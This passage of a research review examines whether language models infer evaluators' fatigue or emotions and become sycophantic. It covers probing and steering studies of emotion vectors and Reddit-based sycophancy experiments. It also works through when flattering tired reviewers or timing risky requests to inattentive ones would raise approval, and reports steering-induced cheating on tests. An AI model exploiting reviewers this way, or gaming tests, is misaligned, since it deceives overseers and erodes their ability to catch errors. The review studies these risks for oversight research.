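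If a measure's errors are random, its correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability. A measure with a reliability of 0.45 could therefore correlate at most 0.67 with how customers actually felt. The true correlation could be far lower, since a model can repeat the same mistake four times.

Krzemińska and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't adapt to individual users on the basis of such unstable scores. This is good advice for product designers, but it offers less protection against a habit learned in training. Averaging four runs raised the number of excellent measures from 31 to 89, and training averages over far more than four conversations. A model can therefore learn that some kinds of message tend to go with easy approval, even if it often misjudges individual messages. It may also respond consistently to a cue that it can't score consistently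 when asked.

High scores on emotional intelligence tests, sometimes cited as evidence that models read people well, show that a model knows a lot about how emotions usually work. A model would need that knowledge to interpret good evidence, but the scores don't show that it can find such evidence in a real person's messages, or that the person would agree with its conclusion. Krzemińska and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro in which language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, averaged 81% on such tests, against 56% for people. The tests typically describe a situation and ask what the person in it feels or should do. The question already contains the relevant facts, and experts or earlier respondents have settled the correct answer. A test might say that Ana has worked for ten hours and is worried about missing her train, whereas an engineer's agent might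 have to infer the engineer's state from the reply "k".

### Stress and fatigue at work

Laboratory studies have inferred stress from how people use a trackpad, mouse or keyboard. In *Stress Tracker* (2020), a controlled experiment, people pressed more of their finger against a trackpad when stressed, and the contact area varied more. By counting either change as a sign of stress, the researchers could detect up to 94% of acute stress events, but accepting either sign also makes false alarms more likely. The signal faded as time passed after the stressful event. *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection* used mouse and keyboard data from a simulated office to predict people's reported stress level, with an F1 score of 0.625. These data seemed to work better than heart-rate variability, even though bodily measures have been used in stress research for longer.

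Stress is much harder to infer in real offices. *One does not fit all* (Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) followed 36 office employees for eight weeks, recording their mouse movements, typing, heart data and reported stress. A model trained on other employees was almost useless for a new one, with a rank correlation of 0.078 between its predictions and the person's reported stress (1 would mean it perfectly ranked their moments from calmest to most stressed). Models trained on each person's own mouse and keyboard data averaged 0.188. The study's best figure, 0.296, came from searching for the best combination of model and data, which tends to inflate the result.

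Other field studies have similar problems. *Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* (2021) found that over seven weeks, people under stress traded accuracy against speed when moving the mouse. But a difficult task could cause both the stress and the movements. *Different Methods to Detect Stress in Knowledge Workers* recorded 38 experts' computer use for five months and found that strain predicted changes in some kinds of mouse use but none in keyboard use. *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors* (2023) again found that models trained on a person's own data clearly beat models trained on a group's data, though accuracy was fairly low overall.

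The gap between personal and general models matters because a chatbot with stored memory may have something like a personal baseline, such as the average message length in Simon Willison's ChatGPT profile. A language model normally receives a finished message, though, without mouse movements or the pauses between keystrokes. *Cognitive Performance Measurements and the Impact of Sleep Quality* (2025) cites large-scale evidence that sleep and the time of day affect how people type search queries, but a model could use changes in typing rhythm only if a developer gave it that data.

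The study closest to the case of a tired evaluator infers fatigue from text alone. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, analysed notes from 129,228 visits to one hospital's emergency department. They trained a simple statistical model to distinguish notes by physicians who had worked at least five of the past seven days from notes by physicians on their first shift in a week. Given one note of each kind, the model would assign the busy physician's note the higher fatigue score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Vicuna-7B, a small language model with no special training for the task, scored 53.5%. It is far weaker than current models, so its score is little evidence of what they could do.

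Although 60% is a poor score, the model seems to have detected fatigue in general, not just a busy week. Its fatigue scores were also higher on overnight shifts and after a physician had seen many patients, though it hadn't been trained to predict either. Busy physicians' notes were more predictable from word to word, with fewer words like "think" and "believe" and more like "clear" and "never".

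This last pattern makes confidence harder to infer. A tired evaluator might write "clearly fine" where a rested one would write "I think this is fine", and a model that took the wording at face value would infer that the tired evaluator was confident. None of these studies tested how accurately a model can infer confidence.

### Predicting approval without reading emotion

It's tempting to conclude that models are too bad at reading people to exploit them. But training rewards approval, and a model can predict approval without a correct account of anyone's feelings. What it needs is a cue c, such as a one-letter reply, that shows which kind of answer will do better:

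Δ(c) = P(approve | flattering answer, c) − P(approve | honest answer, c)

Flattery is advantageous whenever Δ(c) is positive. The formula doesn't include the evaluator's state. That state may explain why Δ(c) is positive, but there may be another explanation.

A model that always took "k" to mean tiredness would often be wrong about the engineer, who may simply trust the agent or be reading on her phone. But if tiredness, trust and a small screen all make her less likely to read the ninth command in a batch, the model would still correctly predict less careful review, the one thing that affects its reward. An agent could even ignore her wording and just count prompts, since Anthropic's paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

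Hsu and colleagues provide some evidence that a poor measure of someone's state can still predict their decisions. They looked at the share of physicians' tests for heart attack that came back positive. A low share suggests that physicians are testing the wrong patients. The number of days a physician had worked didn't predict this share, but the fatigue score from the notes did. The share was about 18% lower for each standard deviation increase in the score. One explanation is that the score, though often wrong about a physician's workload, reflected how tired the physician was better than days worked did. A bad night's sleep might affect someone's writing and judgment without appearing in the schedule.

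The result rests on 1,017 tests and only just reaches statistical significance, so the true effect could be close to zero. It also shows only that physicians whose notes looked tired made worse decisions when nobody was trying to influence them. Signs of tiredness could help an agent choose when to make a risky request, but not necessarily whom to flatter, since a careless evaluator may approve an honest answer as readily as a flattering one.

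### When a cue is too weak to use

Poor accuracy can remove a model's incentive to flatter tired evaluators. If the fatigue scores of busy and rested physicians followed bell curves of equal width, ranking 60% of pairs correctly would mean classifying about 57% of individual notes correctly. Suppose evaluators' messages are equally informative and, as in the earlier example, a fifth of evaluators are tired. Obvious flattery would then need about 84% accuracy to increase approval, so a model using this cue would lose approval by trying it. Subtle flattery would need about 57%, so the model would gain or lose little approval.

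An AI system could gain slightly more approval by flattering only the people whose messages look most tired. Under the same assumptions, the best policy is to flatter about 19% of people, which raises their approval by 0.8 percentage points and overall approval by 0.15 points. Researchers would need roughly 25,000 ratings of each kind of answer from this group to distinguish the 0.8-point difference from chance. A popular chatbot could easily collect that many, but a paid annotation project might never do so.

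Cues also accumulate over a conversation. Ten messages, each as informative as one physician's note, would raise the accuracy from 57% to about 72% if their errors were independent. In practice the errors would be correlated, because a naturally terse person will be terse in all ten. A record of how that person usually writes would remove some of this shared error, which is another reason stored memory could make a weak cue useful.

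### The harm of misreading

A model that misreads an evaluator's emotional state and adapts to it can weaken oversight without gaining anything. For example, an engineer might type "no. wrong table" because she has spotted a real mistake. An agent that reads her objection as irritation might apologise warmly and offer a simpler summary, when she needs to see which tables the command affects. The models that Li and colleagues tested had low precision, which suggests that such errors could be common, at least when a model looks for emotions in every message.

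The errors may also be unevenly distributed. Hsu and colleagues found that notes about Black and Hispanic patients received higher fatigue scores than notes about white patients, although the physicians' workloads didn't differ. For Black patients, the gap was more than twice as large as the difference between overnight and other shifts, and for Hispanic patients it was nearly four times as large. Physicians may have paid these patients less attention and written the sort of notes they write when tired, or the score may have reflected something else in the notes. Either way, a system that used the score to measure tiredness would partly be measuring the patient's race or ethnicity. Similarly, an evaluator could look tired to a model because of the material she was reviewing. She could also look tired because she had used AI to draft her comments, since the language model's text in the same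 study received higher fatigue scores than the physicians' own.

There is little evidence about other groups. Li and colleagues recruited only in the United States and couldn't find enough Hispanic or non-binary participants to include them as groups. People who shared a writer's age group, gender and race read the writer's emotions slightly better than people who didn't, so a model that learned mainly from one population's writing might misread evaluators from another. Training would correct this only if the evaluators noticed the mistakes and rated the answers lower. An evaluator who received a shortened warning because she seemed tired, for example, may have no way of knowing what it left out.

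## What models represent internally about the other speaker's emotions

A model's text does not show everything the model has inferred about an evaluator, so researchers also study its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word). The model updates these numbers layer by layer before predicting the next token.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from these numbers. Researchers take the activations x from texts they have labelled and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score

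w · x + b

is high when the text is, say, angry and low when it isn't. In steering, they add a pattern v to the activations while the model runs, and watch how its behaviour changes:

x → x + βv

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an accurate probe shows that information about emotion is present in a model's activations, but not that steering, which pushes the activations in the same direction, will change what the model writes. For example, a probe might detect an engineer's irritation in activations that have no effect on the agent's next request.

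### Vectors for 171 emotion words

Anthropic's interpretability team has published the most detailed study of this kind. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, derived a vector for each of 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average across all emotions:

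vₑ = (mean activation for emotion e) − (mean activation across all emotions)

Finally, they removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral conversations, since these probably reflected something else.

The vectors respond to more than vocabulary. In one test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector is more active when the dose is 8,000 mg than when it is 1,000 mg in an otherwise identical message. The user isn't frightened, so the vector reflects the danger, and perhaps the worried reply Claude is about to give, rather than the user's mood. In another test, the vectors' activity just before a reply predicted the reply's emotional tone (a correlation of 0.87) better than their activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

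### Whose emotion it is

To separate the two speakers' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues generated conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each with a randomly assigned emotion. An excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant, for example. From these conversations, they derived four vectors for each emotion, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and who was speaking.

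| | While the person speaks | While the assistant speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Person's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker vectors for an emotion were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker vectors. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly orthogonal, so a shift along one barely changes the measurement along the other. The pattern held when the researchers renamed the characters "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude therefore seems to have one representation for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party, with none specific to the user.

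For oversight, this means an agent writing to an irritated engineer can represent her irritation internally without sounding irritated itself. The researchers think the model mostly acquired this ability in pretraining, when it learned to predict human writing, including dialogue. This suggests that training on feedback wouldn't have to create the ability, only connect it to whatever wins approval.

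The other-speaker vectors also seem to encode something about how to react to the other person's emotion. When the researchers added the vector for an angry other speaker to Claude's activations after the greeting "Hi, Claude.", Claude apologised. The vector for a nervous other speaker made it tell the user not to worry. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" were "sorry", "guilty" and "docile". Those closest to "the other speaker is nervous" were "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated", and responding in those ways might make a nervous person feel worse.

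A docile reply to an angry evaluator could mean the model has abandoned a correct point, but the experiment didn't measure that. The similarities are modest, at most 0.36, where 1 means the same direction. Claude wrote the conversations, and may have followed the randomly assigned emotion pairs more closely when the assistant's emotion was a natural reaction to the person's. Some steered replies made little sense. With the vector for a surprised other speaker, for example, Claude welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership.

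### Whether the record lasts

The emotion vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the next few words. They don't appear to keep a running record of an engineer's state, which matters because a tired engineer stays tired between messages.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting record with a different probe, which chose among 15 emotions. They trained it on conversations and stories, each with a preamble describing the speaker's true emotion. The speaker then expressed that emotion, hid it, or talked about something else.

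| What the speaker did | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hid it behind another emotion | 76% |
| Talked about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Wrote a story about characters with another emotion | 76% |
| Discussed someone else's emotion | 83% |

Even the lowest figure is well above the roughly 7% expected from guessing. But when the researchers ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. They suspect it had learned quirks of their artificial data. The preambles are another reason for caution, because evaluators don't begin a session by describing how they feel. Even with a preamble, the probe did worst in the neutral-topic condition, which is the closest to an evaluator discussing a database.

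The researchers conclude that any lasting record of a speaker's emotion is either in a form that a linear probe can't read or implicit in information that the model looks up when needed. The second would be enough for an agent to exploit. Language models retrieve information from earlier in a text through a mechanism called attention, and the researchers found signs of this happening with emotions. When a passage described one person as calm and another as upset, then mentioned the calm one again, the "calm" vector became active again. The engineer's terse replies from eight o'clock are still in the agent's context at eleven, so the agent could consult them without having kept a record of the engineer's mood.

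Some evidence also suggests that traces of emotion last longer than the word "local" implies. In the Anthropic study, a remark that a marriage had been going badly still affected Claude's later layers while it read an unrelated sentence about a party. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) cites work by Zhang and Zhong in which emotional information persisted over hundreds of tokens. These results don't necessarily conflict with the failed search, because a trace of an emotional passage isn't a record of how a particular person feels.

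### Warmth and sycophancy

In the Anthropic study, Sofroniew and colleagues also link emotion vectors to sycophancy. They tested Claude in conversations where people make very unlikely claims, such as that a dead grandfather communicates by flickering the lights. Claude rarely gave in completely, but the "loving" vector was most active during the most supportive parts of its replies and less active when it gently suggested another explanation.

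Steering showed that emotion vectors causally affect sycophancy. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude asked how many paintings had *not* come true and suggested a dated, witnessed test. Adding the "loving" vector at a tenth of the activations' usual size made Claude call the paintings "a profound gift". Subtracting the same amount made it reject the belief more bluntly than it had without steering. Subtracting "calm" instead made Claude swear and demand, in capital letters, that the user see a psychiatrist.

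The researchers steered with the vectors from the stories, which resemble those for the present speaker. The result is therefore about what happens when the assistant's side of the conversation becomes more loving. It doesn't show that Claude flatters people more when they seem tired or upset. Testing that would require steering with the other-speaker vectors and measuring sycophancy, and the paper reports no such experiment.

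Claude's warmth also doesn't seem to depend much on the user's mood. The "loving" vector rose before Claude's reply to each of eight test messages, which ranged from a user who had just lost a job to one delighted by ancient honey. If that makes replies more sycophantic, it would probably do so whether the person was tired or alert. Training can also make replies less sycophantic. When a user called Claude "basically perfect", the version before post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) replied that it was flattered. The finished model replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable, and its "happy" and "jubilant" vectors were less active.

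In another experiment in the study, the researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly and steered it with the "desperate" vector. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the vector strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. Sometimes Claude cheated without any sign of emotion in what it wrote. If the other-speaker vectors can work in the same way, an agent's response to an evaluator's mood might not show in its tone, and people reading its output could miss it.

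### Emotion inference in open models

Outside researchers can't run these experiments on Claude, but they can on models whose weights are public. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, studied ten such models, using short accounts of events whose writers had reported their own emotions. Probes identified the emotion most accurately from about the middle layers onwards. When the researchers copied middle-layer activations from one account into the model's processing of another, its answer often switched to the first account's emotion. In the smallest model, they could also change the answer by altering how responsible someone else seemed for the event. More responsibility produced more "anger" answers, and less produced more "guilt".

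Tak and colleagues analysed only accounts for which the model's emotion label matched the writer's own. That is reasonable for studying how correct inferences work, but it doesn't measure how often models read people correctly. They also prompted the model to name an emotion, whereas the engineer asked her agent to change a database.

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, tested whether models represent emotion without being asked to identify it. They trained probes for six basic emotions on five Llama and Gemma models, with and without an instruction to identify the emotion. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe correctly classified up to 73% of personal accounts without the instruction, compared with 81% with it. On tweets, accuracy was 57% without the instruction and 81% with it. The model seems to encode emotion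 by default, but less clearly when the task doesn't require it. The later layers preserve emotional information when the answer depends on it, but otherwise they can replace it with information more useful for predicting the next word. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about which layers hold emotional information.

Emotion vectors from one dataset worked almost as well on the others, which suggests they capture something general. But the models reasoned poorly about emotion. On a harder test with six options per question, the same Llama model chose correctly 27% of the time, or 43% when told to think step by step. Models of this size are much less capable than current ones, so the scores matter less than the gap between what a probe can find in the model and what the model can work out explicitly.

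Probes can detect emotion even in text without emotional words. Keeman wrote 96 such scenes, including one of a table set for two with a photograph and a small urn at one place. In all six models he tested, probes separated the emotional scenes from neutral ones essentially perfectly. They were 1–7% less accurate at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed than they were with ordinary emotional text, and the drop was largest in the smallest models. A model may therefore detect that something is wrong without identifying the specific emotion. That could be enough to change how it treats an evaluator, though an evaluator may give much weaker cues than an urn, such as a typing error.

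The structure found in Claude may not exist in every model. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) used a similar method on smaller models and separated emotions, but their vectors weren't arranged from pleasant to unpleasant as they were in Claude.

### Models of the user

A model can infer more than emotion about the person it is talking to. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who extracted a model's internal estimates of a user's age, gender and socioeconomic status, and changed its behaviour by altering them. These traits are lasting, so the results provide little evidence about how a model handles a temporary state such as tiredness.

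*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) connects such estimates to a safety decision. It compresses what a model has inferred about its user into a single vector that researchers can read and edit. Editing the inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same harmful request. This is stronger evidence than any probe result that a model's picture of its user can affect its behavior. However, the result concerns intent rather than emotion, and a model should consider intent when deciding whether to help. The experiments also covered only one layer in each of three similarly sized models and didn't test whether the vector follows a user's changing state through a long conversation.

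### Tiredness and confidence

Sofroniew and colleagues write that models presumably also represent fatigue, but they chose to focus on emotions. Still, their list of 171 words includes "tired", "weary", "worn out", "stressed" and "self-confident", and they derived an other-speaker vector for each word. They also made a vector for tiredness that a speaker feels but doesn't show. The paper doesn't report whether any of these vectors can be used to identify users who are actually tired, or how Claude behaves when steered with the vector for "the other speaker is tired".

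How the vectors cluster is a reason not to assume they would work. When the researchers sorted the story-based vectors into ten clusters, "tired" landed with "bored", "lazy" and "indifferent", but a bored evaluator may need different handling from an exhausted one. "Self-confident" landed with "smug", "greedy" and "triumphant". That grouping sounds like a boastful character in a story and has little to do with how sure an engineer is that a column is safe to delete.

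## Whether models become less candid when told how someone feels

Researchers can also study the effect of a person's feelings without looking inside a model. They state in the prompt that someone is sad or lonely, then test whether the model's answers are less candid than when the prompt leaves this out. The model therefore doesn't have to infer the feelings from cues such as typing errors.

### Sycophancy without emotion

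The first large studies of sycophancy varied people's opinions, not their moods. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues used test questions written by language models and found that sycophancy can increase with capability and with RLHF training, according to *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026). In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked models for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, adding remarks such as "I really like the argument". *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) credits the 2023 study with tracing sycophancy to human preference data, since people tend to favour answers that agree with them.

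Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that recent models rarely give up a plain fact under pressure. They tested eight models from eight developers, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. In each conversation, the model answered a question, then a scripted user pushed a wrong answer or a one-sided stance three times.

| What the user pushed | How often the model had adopted it by the end |
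|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a simple factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refuted by one clue | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle, refuted only by several clues together | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody has measured | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| Approval of the user's personal choice | 77.0% |

On the harder puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the puzzle themselves and 3.5% of the time when they could. The researchers retested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning, and neither adopted a wrong answer to any reasoning problem. An agent that can search the code for uses of a column is therefore better placed to resist an engineer who insists that nothing uses it than an agent that can't check.

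In some conversations, the user began each attempt to persuade the model by expressing joy, despair or a changing mood. This did not make the user more persuasive. The model came to agree with the user 15.0% of the time after plain repetition and 13.2% after emotional appeals, and on matched questions the emotional version lowered the rate by 3.2 percentage points.

One result suggests that models respond to changes in a user's mood. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed 85% of personal choices while the user was joyful, but 30% one turn later, when the user's mood had turned to despair. When the user had been in despair from the start, it endorsed 72% at the same point. The change in mood seems to have affected its answers more than the despair itself, which could be relevant to an evaluator whose messages become more distressed over a work shift. However, the test covered only one model and one wording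 of the script.

All of these users argued for something, but even if a tired evaluator doesn't argue at all, a model could leave out a criticism she needs to hear.

### The same story from a stranger and from the user

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) measured such omissions. The researchers took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 400 from a forum for unpopular opinions. They gave each post to seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

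Each model first judged the post as if a stranger had written it. The researchers asked for its view of "the narrator's actions" in five wordings and took the majority verdict as its independent judgment. They then sent the same post as a message from the user, with no instructions. GPT-4.1 classified the verdicts in the replies, and its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators on a sample of 140.

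In one post, a juror recognises the defendant as someone he disliked at college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the other jurors towards a conviction. When a model was given this as a stranger's story, it called the behaviour highly unethical and potentially illegal. When the story was the user's own, the model noted only that jurors should be impartial. When it was also told that the user had been feeling sad, it called satisfaction at the outcome understandable.

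Models judged many posters more mildly when the poster was the user. They often withheld criticism from users they had judged to be in the wrong as strangers. The rate ranged from 27.7% for Claude to 46.3% for Llama 3.3. Models seldom became harsher. Llama did in 4.0% of the cases where it had first found no fault, and Claude never did.

Some of this gap may come from the instructions, because the researchers asked for an opinion only in the first version. A model given a long story and no question might reasonably offer sympathy instead of a judgment. This difference doesn't affect the results for emotion, which compare replies to the second version with and without a mention of the user's feelings.

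### What a mention of feelings adds

The researchers put a note about the user's feeling in the system prompt, the background instructions a model reads before a conversation. This imitates a product that stores notes about its users. The note described the user as sad, angry, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic.

On the personal conflicts, the seven models withheld criticism more often when told the person felt lonely, by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Distress raised the rate by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8, the smallest increase. Gemini changed most, by 17 to 25 points depending on the feeling, while Claude and Llama changed least.

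On the opinions, models more often responded to a negative feeling by taking no position than by agreeing. GPT-4o changed most. Among the opinions it had rejected when they were presented as a stranger's, the share on which it took no stance rose by 63.2 points when the user was angry and 57.9 points when the user was distressed. It had rejected only about 38 opinions, so these increases amount to 24 and 22 posts. Most feelings made Gemini retreat from its position more often, by 22 to 45 points. Its figures are based on more posts because they include opinions it had partly agreed with. Claude's responses barely changed.

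Li and colleagues call this evasive sycophancy and describe several forms of it. Some replies picked out the least controversial part of a post. For instance, when a user accused political groups of hypocrisy and cited hostile comments online, models replied that online discussions can become heated. Gemini often restated the opinion and added that the issue was complex. DeepSeek tended to turn to the user's feelings, and GPT-5 sometimes asked a question that changed the subject. An evaluator could easily mistake such a reply for a balanced one.

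How the model learned about the feeling also mattered. In a second version, the user mentioned it in an earlier message, such as "I've been feeling sad lately", and the model's reply stayed in the conversation. Claude had changed little when the system prompt described the user's mood, but it now withheld criticism from distressed users 16 percentage points more often than when feelings weren't mentioned. The model may respond more strongly when users state their feelings themselves, and it may also be continuing the sympathetic tone of its earlier reply. A test that used only system prompt descriptions would have underestimated how much less candid Claude becomes when users say they are distressed.

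### Why the result for joy matters

Mentioning the user's joy added 7.8 points, which suggests that models don't hold back only to protect vulnerable people. Mentioning any feeling may make a conversation seem personal, and models may be less critical in personal conversations. This would fit the warmth that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude whatever the user's mood.

Telling the model something neutral about the user, such as that they had been reorganising the kitchen lately, would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers compared the emotional versions only with the bare post. If any personal remark would have added about as much as joy did, loneliness itself accounts for about 5 of its 12.9 points and distress for 2.5 of its 10.3. The true split could be quite different, because joy may have its own emotional effect.

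If a model softens its verdict after any personal remark, the study implies less about tired evaluators, because the model isn't distinguishing vulnerable people from others and so can't be targeting them. Tired evaluators could still get softened verdicts more often if they mention how they feel more often than alert evaluators do.

Li and colleagues' result appears to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that emotional appeals don't work, which may be because the two studies measure different things. Yang and colleagues count a model as yielding only if it endorses what the user pushed. If a model responded to a despairing user by dropping the subject, they would count it as holding firm, whereas Li and colleagues would count it as withholding criticism. A user's emotion could therefore make models less likely to endorse a claim and also less likely to challenge it. Li and colleagues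 also tested an older generation of models than Yang and colleagues did, and developers have since released newer ones than either group used.

### Models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did include remarks that weren't about emotion. They mainly studied what happens when a developer trains a model to sound friendlier. They told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

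The warm models made more mistakes on all four subjects. The paper's summary gives the increase as 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average was 7.43 points, and the averages by subject ranged from 4.9 to 8.6. The larger figures presumably describe the worst combinations of model, subject and added remarks. When the user also stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

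The researchers tested whether the user's situation mattered by adding to each question a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or how much depended on the answer.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| A remark about how much was at stake | 7.42 points |
| A remark about the relationship with the model | 6.55 points |
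| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 points |
| An emotion (average of sadness, anger and happiness) | 8.87 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |

Sadness had by far the largest effect, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. Remarks about the stakes didn't widen the gap either, so the effect of sadness can't come just from adding a personal sentence. This is better evidence for a specific response to vulnerability than the Reddit experiment provides. But each figure compares a warm model with its original version on the same message, so the table shows how much more warmth training lowers accuracy when the user is sad, not how much sadness lowers an ordinary model's accuracy.

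Other checks suggest that the warmth itself raised the error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so they hadn't become less capable in general. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap to 6.99 points. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. A preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported this check for only two models. Instructing the original models to be warm also reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

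No part of this training depended on anyone's approval, so companies that tune their assistants for friendliness could make them less accurate with sad people without rewarding inaccuracy. Standard tests would probably not reveal the problem, because their questions don't mention the user's mood. It isn't clear how many commercial systems have this weakness, because the wording of most of their training data isn't public.

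### Why people reward withheld criticism

Training on ratings can also make a model less candid, because people prefer replies that take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that models do take people's side. They gave 11 models Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other users to be in the wrong, and on average the models endorsed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time.

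The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model over eight turns. In all three, people who got the approving version were more convinced they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the quality of the replies about 9% to 15% higher, their trust in the model 6% to 9% higher, and their likelihood of returning to it about 13% higher. Some described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

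One of the experiments varied the tone separately from the verdict. Participants got either a warm, informal reply or a neutral, machine-like one, and each style came in approving and disapproving versions. Approval of their behaviour affected how they rated quality, whether they would return, and how right they felt, but tone had no significant effect on any of these. A model could therefore earn better ratings by dropping a criticism, without sounding kinder.

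Evasive replies may receive much the same reward as approving ones. The researchers considered including neutral replies as a comparison, but found that people often interpreted them as approval. If this also holds for the non-committal replies that Li and colleagues observed, a distressed user could believe that the model agreed with her.

Participants rated flattering replies higher, but none of the three experiments varied their mood or tiredness, so the ratings don't show whether flattery works better on people in a particular state. On this evidence alone, training on ratings would encourage a model to flatter everyone. The participants were also judging replies about their own behaviour. Paid annotators comparing answers to somebody else's question have less reason to be pleased by approval, and an engineer reviewing a command wants to know whether it will break something.

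### Gentleness and silence

Softening a verdict for an unhappy person can be the right thing to do. Someone who has just written that she's lonely may need company before she needs criticism, and a good friend might wait a day before telling her that she behaved badly. Li and colleagues looked at only one reply to each post, so they can't show whether a model would have raised its criticism later in the conversation.

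However, their scoring doesn't penalise gentleness. They told GPT-4.1 to ignore tone, politeness and emotional support, and to count any criticism of the user's actions, even if partial, conditional or implied. They treated criticism as withheld only if GPT-4.1 found none anywhere in the reply. A reply that sympathised with the juror at length and then suggested he tell the court would have counted as critical. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise scored whether the answers were correct, and a wrong medical answer is no safer because the patient is sad.

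Models also didn't always replace the criticism with good support. They expressed more empathy whenever the prompt mentioned a feeling, and the most in replies that took no position. But the emotional tone of those replies matched the user's post least well, which suggests the comfort was rather generic. Models can also show concern for the user and still give bad advice. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, models offered crisis resources in 303 conversations, and in 53 of them they also endorsed the personal choice the user was asking about.

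The argument for delaying criticism is weaker still when the distressed person is an evaluator, because her approval can take effect immediately. To spare her, an agent would have to postpone its request for approval as well as the criticism.

### Adaptation that helps

Adapting to a person's state can improve the help they get. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a system that uses a webcam to estimate from the user's face whether they are engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. It can change its style in the middle of an answer by giving an example, simplifying the language or summarising. Twenty people used it to learn distinctions between easily confused concepts. Their conversations averaged 73 seconds, compared with 93 with GPT-4o and 100 with Llama 3, and they scored roughly 90% on the questions that followed with all three systems. They felt they had learned more than with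 Llama 3, but the difference from GPT-4o was small and not statistically significant.

No participant noticed the system changing its style. This is a sign of good design when the user is a student, but an evaluator would have more reason to worry, since she couldn't allow for a change she hadn't noticed. The system's goal would also need to change for oversight. Aura's control policy earns a simulated reward when the person seems engaged and loses it when they seem confused, frustrated or bored. But an evaluator's confusion is often useful, because it can mean she has found a gap in the explanation. A system that learned to make her look less confused might fill the gap or distract her from it.

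In *PresenceBench*, Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make good use of information about a person's state. They gave four models a block of text with invented percentages for the user's readiness (capacity to handle a load), flow (focus and momentum) and stability. In some versions they added instructions on how to respond to that state. They also gave the models an equally detailed description of the wrong state, a kind of control that the Reddit experiment lacked.

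People tended to prefer replies written with the correct state to those written with no state, although only three of the eight comparisons clearly ruled out chance. They did not reliably prefer the correct state to the wrong one, so the benefit may have come simply from the general instruction to adapt. The study had only about 30 pairs of replies for each model in each comparison, too few to settle this. The team works for the company that developed the state measure and calls the results exploratory.

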